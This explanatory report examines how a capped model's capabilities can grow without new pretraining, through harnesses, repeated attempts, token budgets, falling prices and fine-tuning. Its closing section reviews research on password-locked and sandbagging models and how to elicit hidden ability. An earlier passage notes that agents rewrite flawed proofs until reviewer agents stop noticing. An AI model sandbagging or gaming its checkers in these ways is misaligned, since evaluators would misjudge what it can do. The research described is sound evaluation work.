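The benchmark paper predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will move behind the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Chain-of-thought prompting, its example, began as an outside technique and later became part of o1. That change required new training, but a developer could add a log, a summary of old messages or retained reasoning to the service around a capped model without new training, and keep selling the model under the same name. ARC Prize already acknowledges that models may use tools behind the API that testers can't see. If such a model's score rose suddenly, an outside tester could not tell from the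 score alone whether the developer had changed the harness or the weights.

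## Repeated attempts and larger token budgets

A fixed model can also score higher in an unchanged harness if people pay for more attempts at each task or let each attempt run for longer. Coverage is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

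1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A model that almost always fails a task on a single attempt can therefore usually solve it if it gets enough tries.

An average success rate of 2% across a whole benchmark does not guarantee the same result. Suppose the model has a 4% chance of solving each task in half of the benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 2%, but 100 attempts per task solve about 98% of the tasks in the first half, so coverage is 49%. Further attempts could add only about one more percentage point. Two models with the same single-attempt score can therefore gain very different amounts from repeated attempts, and testers can tell them apart only by running each task many times.

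### Picking out the correct attempt

Coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. On the task with a 2% chance, a person who picks one of the 100 attempts at random is right 2% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

An imperfect checker recovers only part of the difference. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. A hundred attempts then yield about two correct and five wrong answers that pass, so an accepted answer is right only about 29% of the time. More attempts don't raise that share, because they add correct and wrong passes in the same proportion. If the checker accepted only one in 1,000 wrong answers, the success rate with 100 attempts would be about 84%, close to the 87% with a perfect checker.

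Majority voting, the method behind PaLM's gains on school mathematics, would work here only if no single wrong answer came up more than 2% of the time.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with far more attempts than most users would make. Their benchmarks included competition-style mathematics problems (MATH) and programming-contest problems (CodeContests). They used the same prompt for every attempt.

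| Model | Benchmark | Solved in one attempt | Coverage | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |

The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined two stronger models. DeepSeek reached 56%, but with a problem counted as solved if any of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A programmer with a new bug would not have those tests, so 56% is an upper limit on what the repeated attempts could have achieved in practice.

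The Pythia models' results are an extreme case of the tasks with no chance of success in the example above. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little code. After zero successes in 10,000 attempts, the chance per attempt could still be as high as about 0.03%, but a user might gain nothing from a few thousand more tries.

For most of the other models, coverage rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts increased tenfold. This pattern can arise when a benchmark's tasks vary enormously in difficulty for the model. Ten attempts are enough for many tasks with a one in ten chance of success, a hundred are enough for many with a one in a hundred chance, and so on. If each difficulty level contains about the same number of tasks, each tenfold increase adds about the same number of solutions. Because each step takes ten times as many attempts, the gain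 per dollar shrinks quickly even while the curve shows no sign of levelling off.

There is no automatic way to check answers to new MATH problems, so the researchers tried three ways to choose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers: a majority vote, the answer that a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest gain in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the methods failed to select a correct answer for more than half of the problems the model had solved.

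Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer counts. The researchers read 105 correct solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote for GSM8K, and more than 90% followed valid steps. That check is weaker evidence about Pythia-160M, a tiny model that had 10,000 chances to guess answers that are often short numbers.

### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

The example grids in ARC puzzles can serve as a checker, as they did in Symbolica's harness. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used them this way in 2024. He had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and then try to repair the most promising failures. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly.

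The comparison is slightly uneven because the 5% comes from a single answer per puzzle, while the rules allowed two. The 38-point gain reflects careful prompts and the repair step as well as the number of samples. The examples are also an imperfect check, since a puzzle typically has only three and a wrong rule can fit them all.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the score rose by about the same number of points each time the number of programs per puzzle grew by the same factor, up to 2,048 programs. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a score of 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. That is almost 50,000 times as many programs as 2,048 for 42 more points, or about nine points for each tenfold increase.

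It is unclear how much of this ability came from GPT-4o, because search programs that used no language model also scored about 40% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-4o narrowed the search by proposing plausible programs, but much of the performance came from the search and the checker.

The 100-million estimate assumed that the model and the search method would stay the same, but both changed. *ARC Prize 2024* lists a score of 53.6% for Jeremy Berman, whose method had models revise the better programs over several generations. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites 79.6% for his later version, which used Grok-4 and wrote the rules in English. It also cites 77.1% for another search method at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle. Newer models account for part of these higher scores, but estimates based on brute repetition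 still did not predict well what reaching a given score would take once people had worked on the search.

### Longer attempts on simulated cyber ranges

A larger budget can also go into one long attempt, in which the model sees the results of its actions and corrects its mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, using two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must complete a long series of dependent steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget and had not levelled off. Using the extra tokens required no technical skill from the person running the model. On the harder range, even the best models completed only one or two of seven steps on average.

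Later tests included newer models, and their results were more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models on one range. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving at a low level, probably because it couldn't do the remaining steps, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had stopped improving at a high level.

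Small token budgets understate an agent's capability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, one recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million.

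AISI and the security company Irregular compared models from November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newer models made much better use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Larger budgets would therefore probably help a model whose budget is capped today more than they helped the models of 2024.

### Gains outside cybersecurity

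McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five other benchmarks. The table gives the average gain in score between the budget testers usually allow and the largest budget in the study. Because some budget ranges are much wider than others, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

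| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
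| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores may still have room to rise with more tokens, since the budget rose by less than half and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens did almost nothing, even with more than 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

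These scores resemble coverage more than ordinary performance, because models could submit many answers and a task counted as solved if any was correct. In half of the runs, the harness also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Users rarely have an answer key, so the lower figure is more realistic, but even that is too high unless the user knows which submission to keep.

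McFadyen and colleagues also scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last answer, which lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct fix kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

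### One long run or several short ones

With a fixed budget, people have to choose between one long run and several independent ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster, where a program scores every submission. They gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens per run. They rated the best solution so far with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

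On this scale, taking the best of ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, whatever the task. When the best of ten attempts is compared with one further attempt, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins with odds of ten to one, which is a lead of 400 points.

At first, several of the agents improved faster than this because they learned from their own earlier submissions. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than this, so starting a new run would have used the next tokens better than continuing. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three runs beat a single long run by 264 points, which means the three runs produced the better solution about 82% of the time. Three runs also beat ten short ones, which ended before the agent had learned enough.

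The slowdown came after the harness had summarised the agent's history a few times. Liu and colleagues see it as a context management problem, which a better harness might reduce, as the searchable log did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. They also found that the top ten human finishers in a programming competition kept improving for days and overtook the agents. Looking at the top ten partly selects for people who improved late, but their results show that much better solutions existed than those the agents had found when they slowed down.

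### Google's AI co-mathematician

More computation usually comes with a better harness, so their effects are hard to separate. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system that runs on commercially available Gemini models without special training. A coordinating agent splits a problem into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, and reviewer agents look for errors before the system accepts a result.

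The research organisation Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI entered the questions itself and kept them hidden from the developers. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19%. It solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that at least one other system had solved.

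The 29-point difference has several causes. Epoch AI's standard harness gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a Python interpreter and a strict token limit. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem, no token limit, its own search tools, and access to Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that reasons for longer. Given how much a tenfold token budget helped other models on FrontierMath, extra tokens alone might account for a good part of the gain.

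Tools clearly helped in some cases. On Google's own set of research problems, the system solved a tiling question by translating it into a logic problem for an existing solver, while the plain models looked for a purely theoretical proof.

The reviewer agents have to take the place of a real checker, and they sometimes fail. An agent that cannot repair a flawed proof may keep rewriting it until the reviewer no longer notices the flaw. In other cases, the author and reviewer agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with every round. Google could not fix either problem just by running more rounds.

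### Tasks with and without cheap checkers

Formal mathematics has the most dependable checkers. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof, though a person must still make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Solutions to optimisation problems are nearly as easy to check, since a program can measure how fast code runs or how tightly shapes are packed. Attempts at security exercises can be judged by whether they reach their goal.

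Tests for ordinary software take little compute to run but are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that came with known Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. Incorrect code can also pass the tests, and a system is more likely to produce such code when it makes thousands of attempts.

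Medical advice, essays, research plans and proofs in ordinary prose have no quick automatic check. Experts can judge them, but the experts' time limits the number of useful attempts. For a business strategy or a drug candidate, the real test may take years. AISI found the largest gains from extra tokens where agents could check their own work, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. A model whose weights stayed fixed for ten years could therefore improve a lot at programming while its medical advice stayed about the same, unless someone built better ways to check that advice.

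### Falling prices

These gains require more computation but no new ideas, and computation for an existing model can become much cheaper. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. The price per million tokens fell from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output, as the software developer Willison reported in *o3 price drop*. OpenAI's *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (2025) attributes the cut to more efficient software for running the model and describes the cheaper o3 as the "same exact model". ARC Prize retested o3 afterwards and found no difference in performance, according to the technology site Digitpatrox.

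The Chinese company DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 Pro model by 75% and made the cut permanent in May 2026. The highest rate fell from $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. The price cut is weaker evidence that the model became cheaper to run. Engadget suggests that DeepSeek may have wanted to undercut competitors, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) reports that the company did not say whether a larger supply of Huawei chips was the reason.

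After an 80% price cut, the money that paid for 20 attempts pays for 100. On a task with a 2% chance of success per attempt and a perfect checker, the chance of at least one success rises from 33% to 87%. In the benchmark where the model cannot solve half the tasks, coverage rises from 28% to 49%, but neither result improves without a checker.

With several attempts, a weaker model can solve more tasks than a stronger one at a lower total price. In Brown and colleagues' tests, five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the tasks, while one attempt by GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%. Again, the hidden tests identified the successful attempts.

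Price cuts also make longer runs more affordable. A run of 50 million tokens in AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 on average, and would cost $2 after a cut like o3's, so the same money would buy five times as many tokens. Where scores rise with the logarithm of the token budget, a fivefold increase brings about 70% of the gain from a tenfold one. At the rates in the table above, that would be about eight points on FrontierMath and less than one on SWE-Bench Pro. If the price of running a capped model halved every year, the same money would buy about a thousand times as many tokens after ten years, or three tenfold increases. It is uncertain how much that would raise scores, because the experiments with long runs stop at about 100 million tokens, and some scores had already levelled off by then.

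Extra copies are useful even where nothing can check the answers. After an 80% price cut, a company can run five times as many copies of the model for the same money, each on a different task. Each copy is no more capable than before, but the company gets five times as much work done. For a model that already matches human experts, this could matter more than any rise in its benchmark scores. A limit on spending, unlike a limit on tokens, would also allow more use as prices fell.

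## Fine-tuning a fixed pretrained model, by outsiders and by developers

Fine-tuning trains a model's weights further without repeating the pretraining, whereas prompts, harnesses and larger budgets leave the weights unchanged. The developer can do this, and so can anyone else with a copy of the weights. In some cases it has raised scores on hard mathematics problems by about 40 percentage points.

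### Three ways to continue training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions with good answers, adjusting the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Pretraining works in much the same way, but uses far more text, with far less control over its quality. People or a stronger model can write the example answers. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

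Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA might train two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The thin tables have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many as the original, so training needs much less memory than full fine-tuning.

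Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs no example answers, only a program that can check the model's final answers. A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and r̄ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

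All three methods have usually taken much less computation than pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers of most language models once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. That began to change around September 2024, when developers found ways to put much more computation into training models to reason.

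### About a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary model reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 of these examples, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about seven chip-hours.

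*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples. The table gives both teams' results on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad (AIME 2024), a set of competition problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Test | Base model, tested by Muennighoff and colleagues | After 1,000 examples | Base model, tested by Ye and colleagues | After 817 examples |
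|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

The two teams' AIME scores for the same base model differ by 10 points. The exam has only 30 problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues graded one answer to each, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, but both teams found a large one. The *LIMO* abstract describes a larger rise on AIME, from 6.5% to 57.1%, but the 6.5% is the score of a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions, which had lowered its score below the base model's.

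Muennighoff and colleagues also had a program add the word "Wait" when the fine-tuned model was about to stop reasoning, which often led the model to recheck its work. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then corrected itself after the added word. This method raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or by two problems, though most of the model's overall improvement on AIME came from the fine-tuning. The benefit levelled off after about six additions. The program could also cut the reasoning short, which let the researchers plot accuracy against thinking time. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the curve rose largely because these cuts lowered scores at short thinking times.

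### What the base model had already learned

A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so the fine-tuning probably brought out ability that Qwen2.5 already had. Two other results support this. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, and the model improved a great deal even though, by the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 example answers in *s1* were correct. It seems to have learned to work at length and check itself, which it could learn even from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

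Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and design as the Qwen2.5 model, but its pretraining included a smaller amount of good mathematical text and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500, while Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The two models also had different post-training, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

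Qwen2.5 may have seen some of the test problems, because the 2024 AIME took place months before Alibaba released the model. Muennighoff and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that overlapped with the tests, but they could not remove anything from Qwen's pretraining data. Memorised answers are still unlikely to explain all of the gain. Ye and colleagues also tested on recent Chinese exams, and the score on problems from a 2024 national competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the fine-tuning examples included no Chinese. Gains varied by subject, and the score on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, rose by less than four points.

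The examples also took more work to produce than their small number suggests. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, using strong reasoning models to discard the easier ones, and took some of the solutions from those models. The Gemini model that supplied the examples for *s1* scored 60% on AIME, slightly more than the model trained on them. Another 32-billion-weight model, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1, scored 72.6%. If a capped model were the most capable in existence, its developer would have no stronger model to copy from and would have to rely on human experts or on the model's own best attempts.

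### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*s1* and *LIMO* aimed to show how little training was enough. Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers instead tested how far training could go, fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes this work and compares the result with OpenAI's o3, whose weights are not public, and with open-weight models from other developers.

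The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better than other open-weight models in biology, but the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do.

This is better evidence about the upper end than a test of the released model alone, because the team had the expertise and equipment of a leading developer. It still gives only a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily by reinforcement learning, which had probably achieved much of the easy gain before the experiment, and people who download the weights can use methods they discover in later years.

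### Developer-scale training on the same base

Developers can greatly improve a base model that has had little post-training by doing more of it. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, built on the same pretrained base, the following month. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8%. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on this exam without any new pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues describe R1's training as reinforcement learning in several stages on millions of samples, a much larger effort than their own.

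Other developers have relied on the same approach. In remarks quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that model's performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Epoch AI considers this tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate because it depends on the benchmark and comes from limited data.

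It also cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. Growth that fast cannot last long. If post-training starts at 1% of the computation used for pretraining, it matches pretraining after eight months and uses ten times as much after a year. From then on, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing budget. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the pace could not last much more than another year. Developers also need time to build new tasks and checkers, and larger models take longer to run through those tasks.

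A ban that covered only pretraining would leave this route open. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that could no longer pretrain could move the $200 million to post-training and scale post-training up about a hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training computation had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining computation. If that held over the whole range, the extra post-training would help about as much as the roughly hundredfold increase in training computation between earlier generations of GPT. The estimate probably does not hold that far, because it describes a period when reasoning training was new and most of its easy gains were still available. But even a fraction of that gain could take a model well past the level at which regulators had meant to stop it.

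The ban would also need a precise definition of pretraining. Interconnects counts everything after most of pretraining as post-training, including further training on high-quality web text. By that definition, a developer could keep training a model on new text and still say it had stopped pretraining. Epoch AI raises a related problem with counting computation. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the computation used to train the large one.

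### New ability or better use of existing ability

How much post-training could improve a capped model depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can teach it to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after such training. If the training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

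The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. Given 128 attempts at each Minerva problem, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it. The original model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

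An original model given hundreds of tries might guess some of the answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one correct solution had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

The way GRPO assigns credit helps explain this. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when every attempt at a problem fails, every value in GRPO's formula is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts, this happens 92% of the time on a problem the model solves once in 100 tries, and 99.9% of the time on one it solves once in 10,000. The model therefore learns least from the problems that would require new ability.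 Training also concentrates on methods that already work often, so rarer methods that would have solved other problems can disappear.

Even if reinforcement learning only made existing ability more reliable, it could still make a capped model much more useful. The training needs a checker, but the trained model gives more correct answers on its first attempt even where no checker is available. Yue and colleagues found a lot of room for such gains. The original model's coverage over 256 attempts was more than 40 points higher than the trained model's score on one attempt, for each of the six algorithms they compared. Some of that coverage must come from lucky guesses, so better training probably could not close the whole gap.

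They tested models with at most 32 billion weights and trained them far less than a leading developer would. They left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original. Raising the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly but didn't change the overall result.

### Training that did extend coverage

Yue and colleagues found that one method, training on a stronger model's reasoning, did extend coverage. A 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. R1's solutions included methods that the smaller model would almost never have produced on its own.

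Cai and colleagues combined this with reinforcement learning. They gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, 256 attempts per problem to find the problems it could barely solve or just failed to solve. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems and then trained it with ordinary GRPO. Coverage over 256 attempts on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

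This is good evidence that a few dozen examples can help a model learn to solve problems that it would not learn to solve through reinforcement learning alone. But the new methods came from a teacher, so the result fits with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and is weaker evidence that a model could extend its abilities without outside help.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. It uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, including some whose solutions had a new structure. They still struggled with certain long chains of operations.

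In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model with about a billion weights learned separate skills by supervised fine-tuning, then learned to combine them by reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on combinations it had not seen, compared with 10.5% for a model fine-tuned directly on combined examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. An 8-billion-weight model trained on these pairs by reinforcement learning scored 73.7% on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% when trained the same way on single problems.

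Reinforcement learning does not always produce such gains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that required both. Their scores stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve at all, even though it could do each step separately.

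*Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had. The results may differ because of how often the starting model succeeds by chance. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination of skills that the model sometimes gets right, but it has nothing to learn from if every attempt fails. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that in many settings reinforcement learning can succeed only if the starting model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

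### Where elicitation ends

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to clarify the dispute by separating the training method from its effect. They define a model's "accessible support" as what it can produce in practice with limited attempts, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour within this range more likely, and creation if it extends the range. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, depending on where the example answers or attempts come from.

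Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best possible result of such training gives an answer y the probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β),

where p₀ is the original probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.2, the wrong answer remains more than three times as likely as the correct one. At β = 0.1, the correct answer becomes 44 times as likely as the wrong one. A modest change in the training can thus turn a rare success into the usual answer, and someone who looked only at single attempts would think that the model had gained a new ability. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward.

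Language models give almost every sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so Li and Liu focus on which answers a model can reach in practice. They distinguish answers the model gives regularly, rare answers that appear only over many attempts, answers that need a long series of unlikely steps, and answers that are out of reach. Reinforcement learning can make the rare answers common. To reach answers that need many unlikely steps, developers have to change how the model produces its attempts, for example by saving promising partial solutions, rewarding useful intermediate steps or giving the model tools. Answers that are out of reach require new information or a different model.

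*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* is a position paper without experiments, and its dividing line between elicitation and creation depends on the computing budget. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach with a budget of 256 attempts but within reach with 100,000. As computation gets cheaper, more of what now looks like creation will count as elicitation. The framework is still useful for a cap because it identifies what regulators would have to watch. They could roughly estimate what ordinary reinforcement learning would make reliable by testing the model over very many attempts, but they would also need to track stronger teachers, new tools and search methods, which can take a model beyond that range.

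### Models made to hide an ability

Testers normally can't tell whether they have found everything a model can do. Researchers have therefore built models with a known but hidden ability, so they can measure how much of it each method recovers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained "password-locked" models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. They found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought back the full ability without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too when they could check answers but had no demonstrations.

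In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden ability in password-locked models harder to recover. They added "circuit breaking", which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Good prompts could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task.

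*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results. The first experiments used ordinary models prompted to sandbag, meaning to answer badly on purpose. Fine-tuning on only four correct answers raised Mistral-24B's score on a general-knowledge test from about 24% to 68%. Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 27% to 64%, but its five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Putting five correct examples in Qwen's prompt, without any training, gave 73%. A tester who fine-tuned Qwen only once could have missed much of what it knew.

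Niyigaba and colleagues then tested four Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, whose training had built the suppression into the weights. Besides standard methods, they tried their own, which targets attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. They found the heads whose connections changed most when a model suppressed its ability, and trained a few new parameters there while keeping the original weights fixed. In the "prefill" method, the tester starts the model's reply with words that commit it to giving the correct answer.

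| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training at selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |

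Fine-tuning recovered little from the password-locked models, while simple prompts recovered much more. Greenblatt and colleagues found otherwise, but they used different models and training examples, so the reason for the difference is unclear. On the circuit-broken base model, however, fine-tuning did about as well as the best method, and examples in the prompt did badly. A tester who relied on either method alone would have badly underestimated at least one of the models.

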